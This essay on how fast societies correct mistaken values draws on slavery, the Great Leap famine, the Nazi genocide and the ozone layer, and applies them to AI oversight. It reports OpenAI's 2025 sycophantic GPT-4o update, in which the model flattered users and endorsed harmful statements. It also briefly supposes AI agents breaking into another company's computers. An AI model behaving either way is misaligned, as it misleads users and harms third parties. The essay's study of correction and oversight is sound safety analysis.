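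The slave trade also did not fade because it became less profitable. Brown says the movement against it arose when the trade was at its height. UK Parliament's *What happened next* cites the economic data and how tenaciously slave traders defended their business as signs that the trade was still profitable in 1807. It also asks why, if the trade was wrong or un-Christian in 1807, it had not been so in 1707.

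### Thinking slavery wrong and acting on it

Brown answers that many people had thought slavery wrong and done nothing. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Each side could use the accusation only because both considered slavery blameworthy. Yet very little changed in the short term. People who learned what happened on slave ships often reacted with the horror a reader today would expect, and then went on with their lives.

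He thinks people rarely mobilize around their idea of what is ethical, though he says historians have tended to assume that knowing what people believed can explain what they did. More often, people find a justification for what makes them uncomfortable, because it is hard to know how to act on that discomfort. One justification for slavery was that slaves had been captured in a just war and enslaved as a merciful alternative to death. In the second half of the eighteenth century, critics began to treat this as a convenient fiction.

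Distance also made slavery easier to ignore. Few people in Britain ever saw a slave ship, so abolitionists circulated a diagram of the *Brookes*, a ship from Liverpool, with 454 people packed into its hold. Brown describes the campaign as "making visible what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". Unease grew into a movement partly for political reasons. The American Revolution divided the British elite and ended what he calls a "conspiracy of silence" about slavery in the empire. The reasons were also partly personal. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important figure in the English movement, was still in his twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown can think of only one opponent of slavery, the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet, who did not have some other purpose that mattered at least as much.

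If Brown is right, the speed of correction depended less on moral insight than on whether circumstances gave people a reason to act on it. This is a problem for Abram Demski's guess that sufficiently good general principles will correct particular values. The Germantown protest rested on a principle that every slaveholding Quaker professed, yet Quakers went on holding slaves for most of a century. The principle did win in the end, and Quakers became the core of the later antislavery movement.

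An AI system might not have this human weakness, and could perhaps change its conduct the same day it accepted an argument. But the people and institutions that decide whether to change the system or stop using it would still have this weakness.

### Correction that moved the harm elsewhere

Countries gave up the Atlantic slave trade at different times. British ships carried about 749,000 people in the last quarter of the eighteenth century and none in 1826–1850. Between the same two periods, the number carried on Portuguese and Brazilian ships rose from 673,000 to 1.3 million, and the number on Spanish ships rose from about 6,000 to 401,000. The total for all countries' ships fell by only 12%.

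Navies tried to stop the slave trade that continued. Slavers set out on about 9,000 voyages after 1807, and patrols detained fewer than a quarter of the ships. Only one in three of the detained ships had captives on board. Domingues da Silva and colleagues calculate that the patrols and other interventions diverted about 181,000 people, some 6% of those whom traders carried off. A treaty of 1815 left most of the Portuguese trade south of the equator legal until 1830, and traders moved their business there. Boston University's *Global African Diaspora of Slave Origin* (2023) shows embarkations for the Americas from south-eastern Africa rising from 50,000 in 1776–1800 to 228,000 in 1826–1850. It also shows the much older trade across the Sahara growing from an estimated 700,000 people in the eighteenth century to 1.2 million in the nineteenth.

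The bans probably did prevent some of the trade, because demand for labour in the Americas grew strongly after 1807 and British and American ships would otherwise have carried enslaved Africans to meet it. The bans' effect should be measured against that larger trade, which nobody can count. Even so, a single correction rate describes the decline badly, because embarkations across the whole trade fell by about a quarter of a percent a year for half a century and then collapsed, from 1.8 million in 1826–1850 to 226,000 after 1850.

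### What the correction cost

The hospital board in the illustration could end the mistreatment by giving an order, but ending slavery in the United States took a war. Historians long put the death toll at about 618,000, and a later estimate raised it to around 750,000. In *New estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues compared full census returns and arrived at 698,000, or about one death for every five or six people enslaved when the war began. The war killed 13.1% of white men in the Southern states and 4.9% in the Northern ones, according to a summary of their work in Encyclopedia Virginia.

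Whether the deaths in the American Civil War count as harm from correction or from resistance to it depends partly on where one puts the blame. Southern states seceded to protect slavery, so most of the deaths resulted from the defence of the mistaken value. Either way, they fall within the correction interval, and a full count of accumulated harm includes them. Britain ended slavery in its Caribbean colonies without a civil war, which suggests that abolition did not inevitably require so many deaths. They may have been unavoidable in a country where the enslaved population had grown more than fivefold since the first census. Delaying abolition would also have done harm, since each further year of slavery at the 1860 level would have kept some four million people in bondage.

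A correction that people can see coming may also cause harm before it takes effect. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning slave imports before 1808, so buyers had plenty of notice. Statista's *Estimated annual number of slaves who embarked on ships in Africa* puts the number bound for mainland North America at 569 in 1801, 28,892 in 1807 and 931 in 1808. Other things may have contributed to the surge, but a rush to buy before the deadline is the obvious explanation.

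Harm continued after legal slavery ended. When a navy captured a slave ship, the voyage to a port such as Freetown in Sierra Leone could take almost as long as one to the Caribbean, and many of the Africans on board died before they landed. Officials assigned the survivors to "apprenticeships" and other kinds of labour, some in conditions that differed little from slavery. The apprenticeship that had followed slavery in the British colonies expired in 1838, and planters then lobbied for more workers. From 1840 to 1862, almost all of the 31,000 liberated Africans who left Sierra Leone and St Helena by sea went to Jamaica, British Guiana and Trinidad.

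In the United States, the Black Codes and then the Jim Crow laws restricted the freedom of Black Americans for generations. *Racism, African American Women, and Their Sexual and Reproductive Health*, a review of health evidence, treats these laws as the second period of a history that runs from 1619 to the present, and traces today's health disparities back through that history. The harm may have continued partly because the abolitionists corrected only part of the error. Brown says that most of them expected freed people to go on working much as before, and that just about every European of the time believed in some form of racial inferiority. If the correction interval lasts until the resulting harm stops, it continued past 1888.

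The abolition of slavery is also an imperfect example of self-correction, because self-correction excludes change through outside force. The four Quakers and the British petitioners fit the definition. But planters in Georgia were forced to change from outside, and much of the pressure on Brazil also came from outside. In Haiti the enslaved freed themselves by revolt. The whole process counts as self-correction only if we treat the Atlantic world as a single society that argued and fought with itself, and even then Brown doubts that it was bound to end in abolition.

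### Animal farming

Brown compares how people once regarded slavery to how they now regard eating meat. He says people know that eating meat is cruel and unnecessary but do it anyway "because that's just what we do". The comparison is between the people who take part in each practice, not between the victims. It also assumes that farming animals for food is wrong, which depends on a view of animals' moral status that many people dispute. What follows is conditional on that assumption.

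The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case against animal farming in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that equal suffering deserves equal consideration, regardless of species. Some philosophers reply that only beings that can reason about right and wrong have moral claims on us, or that animals have such claims but much weaker ones. Others think that animals' suffering matters but that killing them painlessly does not wrong them. People also disagree about how much a chicken or a fish can feel.

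The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has figures for land animals slaughtered for meat from 1961 onwards, and Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports that the yearly total has risen continuously for sixty years. Faunalytics' *Worldwide Animal Slaughter Statistics* gives 52 billion for 2004, and the April 2026 update of its *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* gives the latest figure, 87.9 billion for 2024. The newer total covers more species, so the two are not strictly comparable, but chickens make up the great majority of both. At the 2024 rate, people slaughter about 117 billion land animals every sixteen months, which is Sentient Media's figure for the number of human beings who have ever lived.

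Consumption figures give a rough estimate for the 1960s. Sentient Media reports that average chicken consumption rose from 2.86 kilograms per person in 1961 to 16.96 in 2022. The world's population grew from about 3 billion to 8 billion in that time, so total consumption rose roughly fifteenfold. If chickens had weighed the same throughout, the 73 billion that Green Queen cites for 2021 would correspond to about 5 billion a year in the early 1960s. The real number was probably higher, because the birds were smaller. The total for 1975, when Singer's book came out, lies between that level and the 52 billion of 2004. Even at the top of that range, farmers slaughter far more animals each year now than when he stated the objection.

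If Singer is right, animal farming today resembles slavery between 1688 and 1787. Somebody has made the argument against it, a minority accepts that argument, many others feel uneasy, and the practice grows. If the annual total rose at a steady rate from 2004 to 2024, people slaughtered about 1.4 trillion land animals in those twenty years. A cow yields as much meat as many chickens, so someone who gives up beef for chicken may increase the number of animals that suffer while believing that the change is harmless or even kind.

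These counts are incomplete. The FAO records fish only by weight. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* explains that the series also omits animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter, and the egg industry's male chicks are missing too. More importantly, a count of deaths does not measure how much the animals suffered. Much of the case against industrial farming is about how animals live, and the Sentience Institute estimated that 99% of US livestock lived on factory farms in 2017, according to Green Queen. If living conditions changed enough, total suffering could move in the opposite direction from the number of animals.

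The speed of correction is equally uncertain, so nobody can yet say what share of the total harm lies ahead. The number of animals slaughtered grew by 1.85% in 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population, but Faunalytics also finds a long-term trend towards smaller percentage increases. Changes in farming law or in people's beliefs might not show up in this number for many years.

The total harm then depends on how much weight one gives each animal. For someone who thinks chickens have no moral claims, severity is zero and their growing number adds nothing to accumulated harm. Someone who gives harm to an animal a thousandth of the weight of a similar harm to a person would count the 88 billion as 88 million. The thousandth is only an illustration, and no measurement supports it or any other figure. But with numbers this large, even a small chance that animals matter a little could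 make the expected harm very great. If Singer was right, people who wait for certainty before acting will add to the harm every year.

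## Short intervals with mass death: the Great Leap famine and the Nazi genocide

Slavery did much of its harm because it lasted for centuries, but China's Great Leap Forward suggests that a society also has much to fear from mistakes it can correct within a few years. The Communist Party launched this campaign in 1958 and had given up its most extreme policies by 1961. Tens of millions of people had probably starved by then.

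### How the Great Leap Forward led to famine

Mao Zedong, the party's leader, wanted China to outproduce Britain and to reach communism before the Soviet Union did, according to an essay from the Association for Asian Studies. The state took over the whole food supply. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes a system in which about 80% of the population worked in agriculture but no household owned its land. The government banned private grain stores and private trade, fed villagers in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving elsewhere. Around November each year it collected part of the harvest for the cities, for export and for its reserves, and villages had to live on the rest.

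Officials fixed each region's contribution in advance, based on earlier harvests, and took a larger share from regions that grew more. This went badly wrong when harvests fell, because a region that grew more food could be left with less to eat. Suppose two regions have the same population and each needs 60 tons of grain to feed it. Planners expect the first to grow 100 tons and the second 70, so they plan to take 40 and 10. Then both harvests fall by a fifth. The first region grows 80 tons, hands over 40 and keeps 40. The second grows 56, hands over 10 and keeps 46.

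Meng and colleagues found this pattern in the 19 provinces they studied. Death rates were higher where farmers grew more grain per head, but only in the famine years. They estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32–43% of the deaths. They calculate that after the state collected its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside kept an average of about 2,329 calories per person per day. That was more than the 1,871 they allow for heavy labour and healthy children, and almost three times what they think people needed to stay alive. These figures rest on official statistics, which the government corrected only after Mao's death. But the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, several times the recorded share, to push the rural average below survival level.

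Production per head fell by about 15% in 1959. The government blamed the weather, which probably played a part, but it had also moved farm workers into industry. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61% of the fall in output to policy. They add that the state took so much grain that peasants ate too little to work properly. Starving villagers also ate seed and unripe crops, so the famine helped reduce the next harvest.

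Planners might have lowered the quotas if they had known how bad the harvest was, but local officials had strong reasons to hide it. The party had set them impossible targets, and anyone who doubted the figures risked being called a rightist. In Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces, reported grain collections kept rising from 1958 to 1961 while actual collections fell. Nationally, the state raised the share of the harvest it took by about 24% in 1958 and by another 28% in 1959. Beijing later blamed local leaders for exaggerating. Meng and colleagues note that other researchers also blame the central government for preferring to feed the cities and for being determined to meet export targets.

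### The warning at Lushan

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan to discuss the campaign. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised parts of it. Mao treated this as an attack on his political line and purged him, and the party then expelled or punished more than three million members for "right deviation". The autumn collection was about three months away, so the leaders had time to lower the quotas. Instead the state took a larger share than before. Village stores ran out in early 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer, a year after Lushan.

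The purge also reached people who could see the famine for themselves. In Anhui, the deputy governor Zhang Kaifan heard rumours of starvation and objected to the provincial leader's policies. Mao linked him to Peng, and he lost his post. The historian Cao Shuji estimates that 18% of Anhui's people died, the highest share of any province. Some local variation survived, but only where officials quietly disobeyed, as in neighbouring Jiangxi, where the leaders stalled and never fully carried out the campaign. Historians who have compared the two provinces think this saved many lives.

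Ordinary households had lost their means of noticing and correcting the mistake. A family that keeps its own grain can see the store shrinking and eat less. Survivors recalled that the communal kitchens served large meals and then suddenly ran out, though scholars disagree about how much the kitchens added to the death toll. A hungry family could not legally buy grain or move to a district that had some. Eating less, buying grain or moving would each have corrected a little of the error, even if no one in Beijing admitted it.

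From the summer of 1960, the government let households store and cook their own food and grow strips of sweet potatoes, and it sometimes ignored the black market. It also sent workers back to their villages and cut rations in the cities. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, drawing down its reserves by thirty million tons and importing more grain than it exported. At a conference of more than 7,000 officials early in 1962, President Liu Shaoqi blamed human error for 70% of the disaster. After the famine, the state continued to collect grain but took a much smaller share.

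Nobody knows exactly how many people died in the Great Leap famine. Meng and colleagues cite estimates of 16.5 million by the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister and 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter. Coale later raised his figure to 27 million, and other historians have criticised Dikötter's methods. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, a comparison of five famines, gives 30 million as the figure most often mentioned. Estimates far outside this range include 55 million, by the Chinese historian Yu Xiguang, and 3.66 million, by the mathematician Sun Jingxian, who argues that unregistered migration made living people appear to have died. Even Sun's figure is about twice the number of captives who died aboard Atlantic slave ships in more than three centuries.

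The Great Leap famine was partly the result of an error of fact. Mao and his colleagues believed that China had more grain than it did, and accurate reports might have changed their policy. But their values help explain why they had no accurate reports, since they treated warnings about hunger as disloyalty. They also fed the cities first and kept exporting grain. The harm formula covers errors of both fact and values. If the aim of making a poor country prosperous puts a government fairly close to good values, then the famine is one of the worst harms on record under nearly good values.

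### The rate of killing in Operation Reinhard

The Nazi regime did not correct itself, but its genocide of the Jews shows how much harm a state can do in a short time once it directs its whole administration to the task. Historians can use railway records to follow part of the genocide almost day by day.

Operation Reinhard, the Nazi campaign to murder the Jews of German-occupied Poland, killed about 1.7 million people in 1942 and 1943, mostly in gas chambers at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. In July 1942 the SS leader Heinrich Himmler ordered the killing of almost every Jew in the area by the end of the year, according to Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*. The Nazis destroyed most of their records of the operation, but the Israeli historian Yitzhak Arad pieced together a list of 480 deportations from 393 towns and ghettos, giving the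 date, the number of victims and the camp for each train.

The mathematical biologist Lewi Stone turned this list into a daily record of killing. The SS murdered almost everyone within hours of arrival, so the number of people on a train is a good guide to the number killed that day. In *Quantifying the Holocaust*, Stone (2019) then looked for the period when the killing was fastest. The Wire dates this period from 27 July to 4 November 1942 and reports 1.07 million deaths at the three camps in those hundred days. Adding people shot elsewhere and those murdered at Auschwitz, Stone puts the total at more than 1.47 million deaths, or nearly 15,000 a day. That total is over a quarter of all the Jews killed in the war.

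The scale can be checked against a message that the SS officer Hermann Höfle radioed to his superiors in January 1943, reporting the camps' totals. British codebreakers intercepted it. Based on figures from the website Holocaust Denial on Trial, the message implies about 1.25 million deaths at the three camps by the end of 1942. If both counts are right, roughly six-sevenths of those deaths occurred in Stone's hundred days. The historian Alina Bothe told The Wire that the pace was plausible but that the findings were not new to specialists. She also pointed out that the study leaves out comparable killings in 1943.

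The killing slowed after early November because so few Jews were left in German-occupied Poland that the murderers were running out of victims, as Stone explained in the Scientific American interview *A Biologist Reconstructs the Grotesque Efficiency of the Nazis’ Killing Machine*. The Nazis still wanted to kill every Jew within reach, and in May and June 1944 the death rate rose sharply again, mainly at Auschwitz. A fall in harm is therefore poor evidence that values have improved. In Dearnaley's case of AIs that exterminate humanity, the killing would also stop for lack of victims, long before the AIs understood their mistake.

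Stone also compared his estimate with the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda, which scholars had often called the fastest of the century. He put its rate at 8,000 deaths a day over a hundred days, little more than half that of Operation Reinhard's peak. The epidemiologist Peter Tammes objected that a daily rate depends on which days one counts, and that a larger group can lose more people a day because it is larger. In *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, Tammes (2022) instead divided each group's deaths by the total time its members had lived during the period. He found 396 deaths per 1,000 person-months among the Tutsi and 223 among Jews from August to October 1942, which made the killing in Rwanda 1.8 times as fast. His data on the Jews covered only those who were eventually killed, so the true gap was probably wider.

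The absolute rate is needed to calculate accumulated harm, which is a count of victims. The proportional rate shows how quickly a group is disappearing, and therefore how long anyone has to intervene before few people are left to save. In Rwanda, for example, only about 14% of the Tutsi were still alive after three months.

Allied armies ended the Nazi regime in 1945. Because this was outside force, the case cannot show how quickly a society corrects its own values. If Germany had won the war, the interval might have been far longer.

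### Rate compared with duration

The table lists these events alongside the Atlantic slave trade. For the trade, it counts only deaths aboard ship, based on SlaveVoyages' estimates. The famine row uses the range from Meng and colleagues. Six million is the usual figure for the whole Nazi genocide. The last row uses Stone's estimate.

| Event | Length | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
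| Atlantic slave trade, deaths aboard ship, 1501–1866 | 366 years | about 1.8 million | about 5,000 |
| Great Leap famine, 1959–61 | about 3 years | 16.5–45 million | 5.5–15 million |
| Nazi genocide of the Jews, 1941–45 | about 4 years | about 6 million | about 1.5 million |
| Its fastest period, July–November 1942 | 100 days | about 1.47 million | equivalent to 5.4 million |

The slave trade lasted more than a hundred times as long as the famine, but the famine killed people at least a thousand times as fast. At the average rate in the first row, it would have taken over 3,000 years for as many people to die on slave ships as died in the famine, even by the lower figure.

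This comparison leaves out most of the harm of slavery. Many captives died before they reached the coast or after they landed, and the survivors and their descendants spent their lives in bondage. Death and enslavement are different harms, and expressing one as a multiple of the other requires a moral judgement that others may reject. If the table counted years lived in slavery, the first row would be far ahead of the rest.

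The events also differ in intent. The Nazis killed Jews because they wanted them dead. Chinese leaders did not set out to starve the peasants, though they ignored warnings and punished the people who gave them. Slave traders wanted their captives to survive long enough to be sold. The harm formula has no term for intent, which is reasonable in a measure of harm, but events with equal totals may call for very different moral judgements.

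Even with these reservations, the table shows that a short correction interval can still bring great harm. In the famine, this happened because the policy took effect quickly and reached so many people. One government set grain quotas for some 670 million people, and a single autumn's collection emptied village stores across much of the country.

### Central power and the choice of cases

Central power can make a mistake more harmful without making it more likely. Suppose each of ten provinces has a one-in-ten chance of adopting a disastrous farming policy. If they decide separately, one province will fail on average, and its neighbours will have grain to send and better methods to copy. If one government decides for all ten, the average is still one failed province, but there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten fail together. In that case, no province has surplus grain to share or a better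 policy for the others to compare with their own.

The same power can also speed up a correction. Beijing ended the famine largely by ordering grain into the countryside, and a weaker government might have taken longer. But Beijing first had to learn of the mistake and admit it. The purge after Lushan had made both harder, which is why central power is most dangerous when the people who hold it can also punish criticism.

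Two cases are too few to separate these influences, since both regimes concentrated power and suppressed dissent. Differences within China are better evidence. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found that provinces with more radical leaders handed over more grain, and Meng and colleagues report that this accounts for about 16% of famine deaths. The provinces were all under the same central government, so the difference came from how zealously their leaders carried out its policy.

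The famine and the genocide are also a biased sample, because they were chosen for having killed millions. Governments have presumably dropped many hasty policies after a few bad months, and historians have less reason to write about those. A single counterexample can show that quick correction doesn't guarantee safety. But to find out whether fast action usually does more harm, or how often fast mistakes turn into disasters, one would need a list of fast mistakes chosen without regard to how they ended, including those stopped early.

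### The ozone layer

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is an encouraging case of correcting a worldwide mistake. Manufacturers once used these compounds in refrigerators and aerosol cans. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, the chlorine and bromine in them destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned of the danger in 1974. In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out, and every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

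Thirteen years is fast compared with the two centuries between the Germantown protest and the last emancipation, but the harm continued after governments acted because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports a scientific projection that, under current policies, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level over most of the world by 2040 and over Antarctica by 2066. The correction interval will therefore last more than a century, many times longer than the Great Leap famine. Yet the yearly harm has been far smaller than if production had kept growing, because governments acted before most of the ozone was gone.

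Several things made this correction easier than the others. Companies that sold the chemicals had reason to resist, but they could not dismiss or imprison a scientist for reporting a thinner ozone layer. Researchers in other countries could also repeat the measurements. People already wanted to avoid skin cancer, so no one had to change their mind about who matters. An error about whose suffering counts may last much longer, even where critics can speak freely, as the Germantown protest showed.

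## How AI changes the balance between acting and correcting

Governments limited the damage to the ozone layer by cutting production of ozone-destroying chemicals while most of the ozone was still there. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in *But exactly how complex and fragile* that the danger from slightly wrong values in AI may similarly depend on whether repair keeps up with damage.

Her essay responds to the claim that any small error in an AI's values would ruin the future. She suspects that this claim assumes an AI that abruptly seizes control of the world and keeps its first values forever. If AI instead gradually becomes a large part of the world's systems, while people can still modify it, change its jobs and build new versions, the comparison that matters is "the speed of correction vs. the speed of AI influence growing".

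In the toy model, k is the correction rate and g is the growth rate. Grace is mainly interested in whether people can correct AI's values deeply enough before AI controls most decisions. Accumulated harm also depends on how far k exceeds g. For example, if a system starts out doing one unit of harm a year, the total harm is 10 units when k exceeds g by ten percentage points and 100 units when it exceeds g by one point, though the values end up the same.

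Grace says she has seen little analysis of how large these effects are, and that it isn't obvious to her that they look bad. The world is already full of things that are not aligned with broad human values, such as corporations, political processes and some strange individuals, and of things that pull them back, such as laws, social pressure and individual crusades. She thinks imperfect AI might be no worse than what we have, and might even help pull misaligned things back. She also expects machine learning to produce milder errors than a hand-written list of values. A person describing a face might forget the nostrils, whereas a trained model's representation of a face is usually very like a face. One reader replied that her view depends mostly on the possibility of self-correction, and called this a major crux.

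Her comparison with existing institutions is reasonable as long as AI acts at about the speed those institutions were built for. Laws and crusades have to contend with corporations whose managers also work at human speed and take months to open a factory. Even so, campaigners against the British slave trade needed twenty years after founding their society to win an act of Parliament.

### A century of progress in a decade

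*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the best-known case for expecting technological progress to speed up greatly. It argues that AI will probably drive a century of progress in less than a decade once it can do the work of human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies companies could run by about 25 each year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little to it. But once AI contributes about as much as all human researchers, the total starts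 growing at something like AI's rate.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow 600-fold, or slightly less than doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, electricity shortages stop developers from using more computing power for training and AI does not start a self-sustaining cycle of self-improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, that is roughly a ten-million-fold increase, enough in their model for over three hundred years of progress.

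Thinking is only one part of research. Laboratories have to be built, and a drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, and suppose that it might raise the effort required another tenfold. But they argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so it can be fast even if medicine doesn't advance. Abundant AI labour could also design better experiments and learn more from existing data. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

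Projecting growth rates like these ten years beyond a point that nobody has reached is very uncertain. But the worry about accumulated harm depends only on the weaker claim that AI will speed up action more than it speeds up correction.

### The processes that do not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

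If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, as in the toy model when action and correction both run ten times faster. But people can't think, talk or learn ten times faster, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. They compare it to a century of ordinary technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

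MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, to speed up most. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, would speed up less. Human decisions would speed up least, even with very good AI advisers, because people would still have to understand the advice and institutions would still have to act on it. Societies also learn by trial and error, often over a lifetime, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would be too slow. They claim that rapid progress would bring problems of its own, but not that it would be worse than ordinary progress.

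Moral correction has mostly relied on the slow processes on this list. The Germantown protest had to go through a monthly, a quarterly and a yearly meeting. British abolitionists had to persuade members of Parliament, wait for a favourable moment and try again when they lost. If technology had changed ten times as fast, their twenty-year campaign would have spanned two hundred years' worth of new technology, including new ways to profit from the slave trade.

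In the toy model, yearly harm stays level only if the error halves in the time it takes activity to double. The table applies this rule to the growth of the eighteenth-century Atlantic slave trade and to the growth rates from MacAskill and Moorhouse.

| What is growing | Growth per year | The error must halve every |
|---|---|---|
| People embarked on slave ships | about 1% | 70 years |
| Human research effort | about 4% | 18 years |
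| AI research effort, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 5 months |
| AI copies, at early-2025 rates | 25-fold | 11 weeks |

The last column is an illustration, not a forecast. Many of the copies a company could run would do trivial work, so the number of copies is not the number of consequential decisions, and 25-fold growth cannot last for long. Still, the gap between 70 years and 11 weeks is large enough to allow for considerable error in the estimates. Nothing in the history of slavery suggests that a society can halve a moral error in 11 weeks, although a software company can fix a fault in that time, and often much sooner.

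### One error in many copies

Doctors who work in the same hospital make different mistakes. One may take a patient's pain too lightly, but the next doctor on duty may notice and prescribe something. Copies of an AI model all run on the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so they all share any mistaken value. A second opinion from another copy will usually repeat the error. A hospital that relies on these copies also loses the differences between wards that could have alerted somebody to the error, much as China lost the differences between provinces when one government set farming policy for all of them.

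A model can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. It can reach an enormous number of people from the first day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a notice from the spring of 2025, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That is about three-quarters of the number whose grain quotas Beijing set in 1959. The Chinese state needed millions of officials to apply one policy to that many people, and OpenAI can do it with a software update. The severity is not remotely comparable, because a chatbot cannot take anyone's harvest.

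One such update went wrong in April 2025. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Thursday 24 April the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and it finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful statements. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

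The correction interval was therefore about five days, which is very short by historical standards. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much harm the update did, but with so many users, even a rare effect quickly reaches many people. If one in ten thousand weekly users had acted on bad advice from the new version, a proportion invented here for illustration, that would have been 50,000 people.

Some actions are over before anyone can correct the system responsible. Suppose a developer's AI agents spend three days breaking into another company's computers, and the developer discovers a week later that the agents were its own. Any changes it makes then might prevent another attack, but they come too late to shorten the first.

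### Fixing a behaviour and correcting a value

OpenAI could act quickly in April 2025 partly because it already considered flattery a fault. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages flattery. The company also had an earlier version of the model to return to, which people found more balanced.

In the hospital example, the system that ignores pain its patients cannot report is much harder to repair. If its makers and the doctors have never given weight to such pain, nobody has documented the omission as a fault. Every earlier version has the same omission, so restoring last month's software, which the staff can do in an afternoon, will still leave the infants without relief.

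Even in the flattery case, restoring the old version did not remove the cause. OpenAI explains that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Changing the system prompt on Sunday night reduced the damage, but an instruction can change how a model behaves in conversation without changing the tendencies it learned in training. To address the cause, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Those reforms take longer than a rollback, and it is harder to tell when they are complete.

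Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had also warned that the model "felt" slightly off. But the formal evaluations used to approve launches looked good, because none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users is the most worrying part of the story, because the approval that had probably helped to make the model flatter people then counted as evidence that the model was good. The test that was supposed to catch the error was partly subject to it. The same could happen with any value that users get wrong, which would put them in the position of Wei Dai's distorted overseer. If most relatives and doctors in the hospital gave no weight to unreported pain, a trial would show that they were satisfied with the system, and perhaps even that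 they preferred it to one that kept interrupting them about the infants.

A single correction rate, k, for AI would therefore be misleading. Where developers already regard a behaviour as a fault, k can be very high, and an error can disappear in days. Where they hold the mistaken value themselves, k depends on how quickly people change their minds, and having software that is easy to replace does not speed that up. AI increases the pace and reach of action in both cases.

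### Fewer errors and more harm

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue briefly in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a falling error rate is not enough to make the number of mistaken actions stop mattering. Their paper is mostly about whether cheap AI models will catch up with expensive ones, and they show that the answer depends on how one measures performance. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the cheap models eventually catch up because no model can score above 100, but on a scale without a ceiling the gap may last or grow.

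Misalignment is one of their examples. Researchers often measure it by how frequently a model misbehaves on a fixed set of tasks, which gives a score between 0 and 100%. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. Fogelson and colleagues therefore suggest that expected harm may be a better measure:

H = ε · rᵗ

Here ε is the proportion of the time that the model misbehaves, t is time, and r is the factor by which the harm from each instance of misbehavior grows per unit of time. If that harm doubles every year, r is 2.

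Suppose that a developer halves the rate of misbehaviour every year, while the harm per instance triples. These figures are illustrative.

| Year | Rate of misbehaviour | Harm per instance | Expected harm per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1% | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 9 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 27 | about 68 |

After three years the model misbehaves an eighth as often, but the expected harm per action has more than tripled because each misbehavior does much more harm. The developer could still truthfully report steady progress on safety. If the rate of misbehavior halves each year, expected harm per action rises whenever r, the factor by which the harm from each misbehavior grows each year, is greater than 2.

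The formula gives the harm of an average action but doesn't include the number of actions. If that number also doubles every year, total harm goes from 20 units in the starting year to 540 three years later. In the toy model, severity was fixed, so k only had to exceed g. If severity also grows, k must exceed the sum of the two growth rates.

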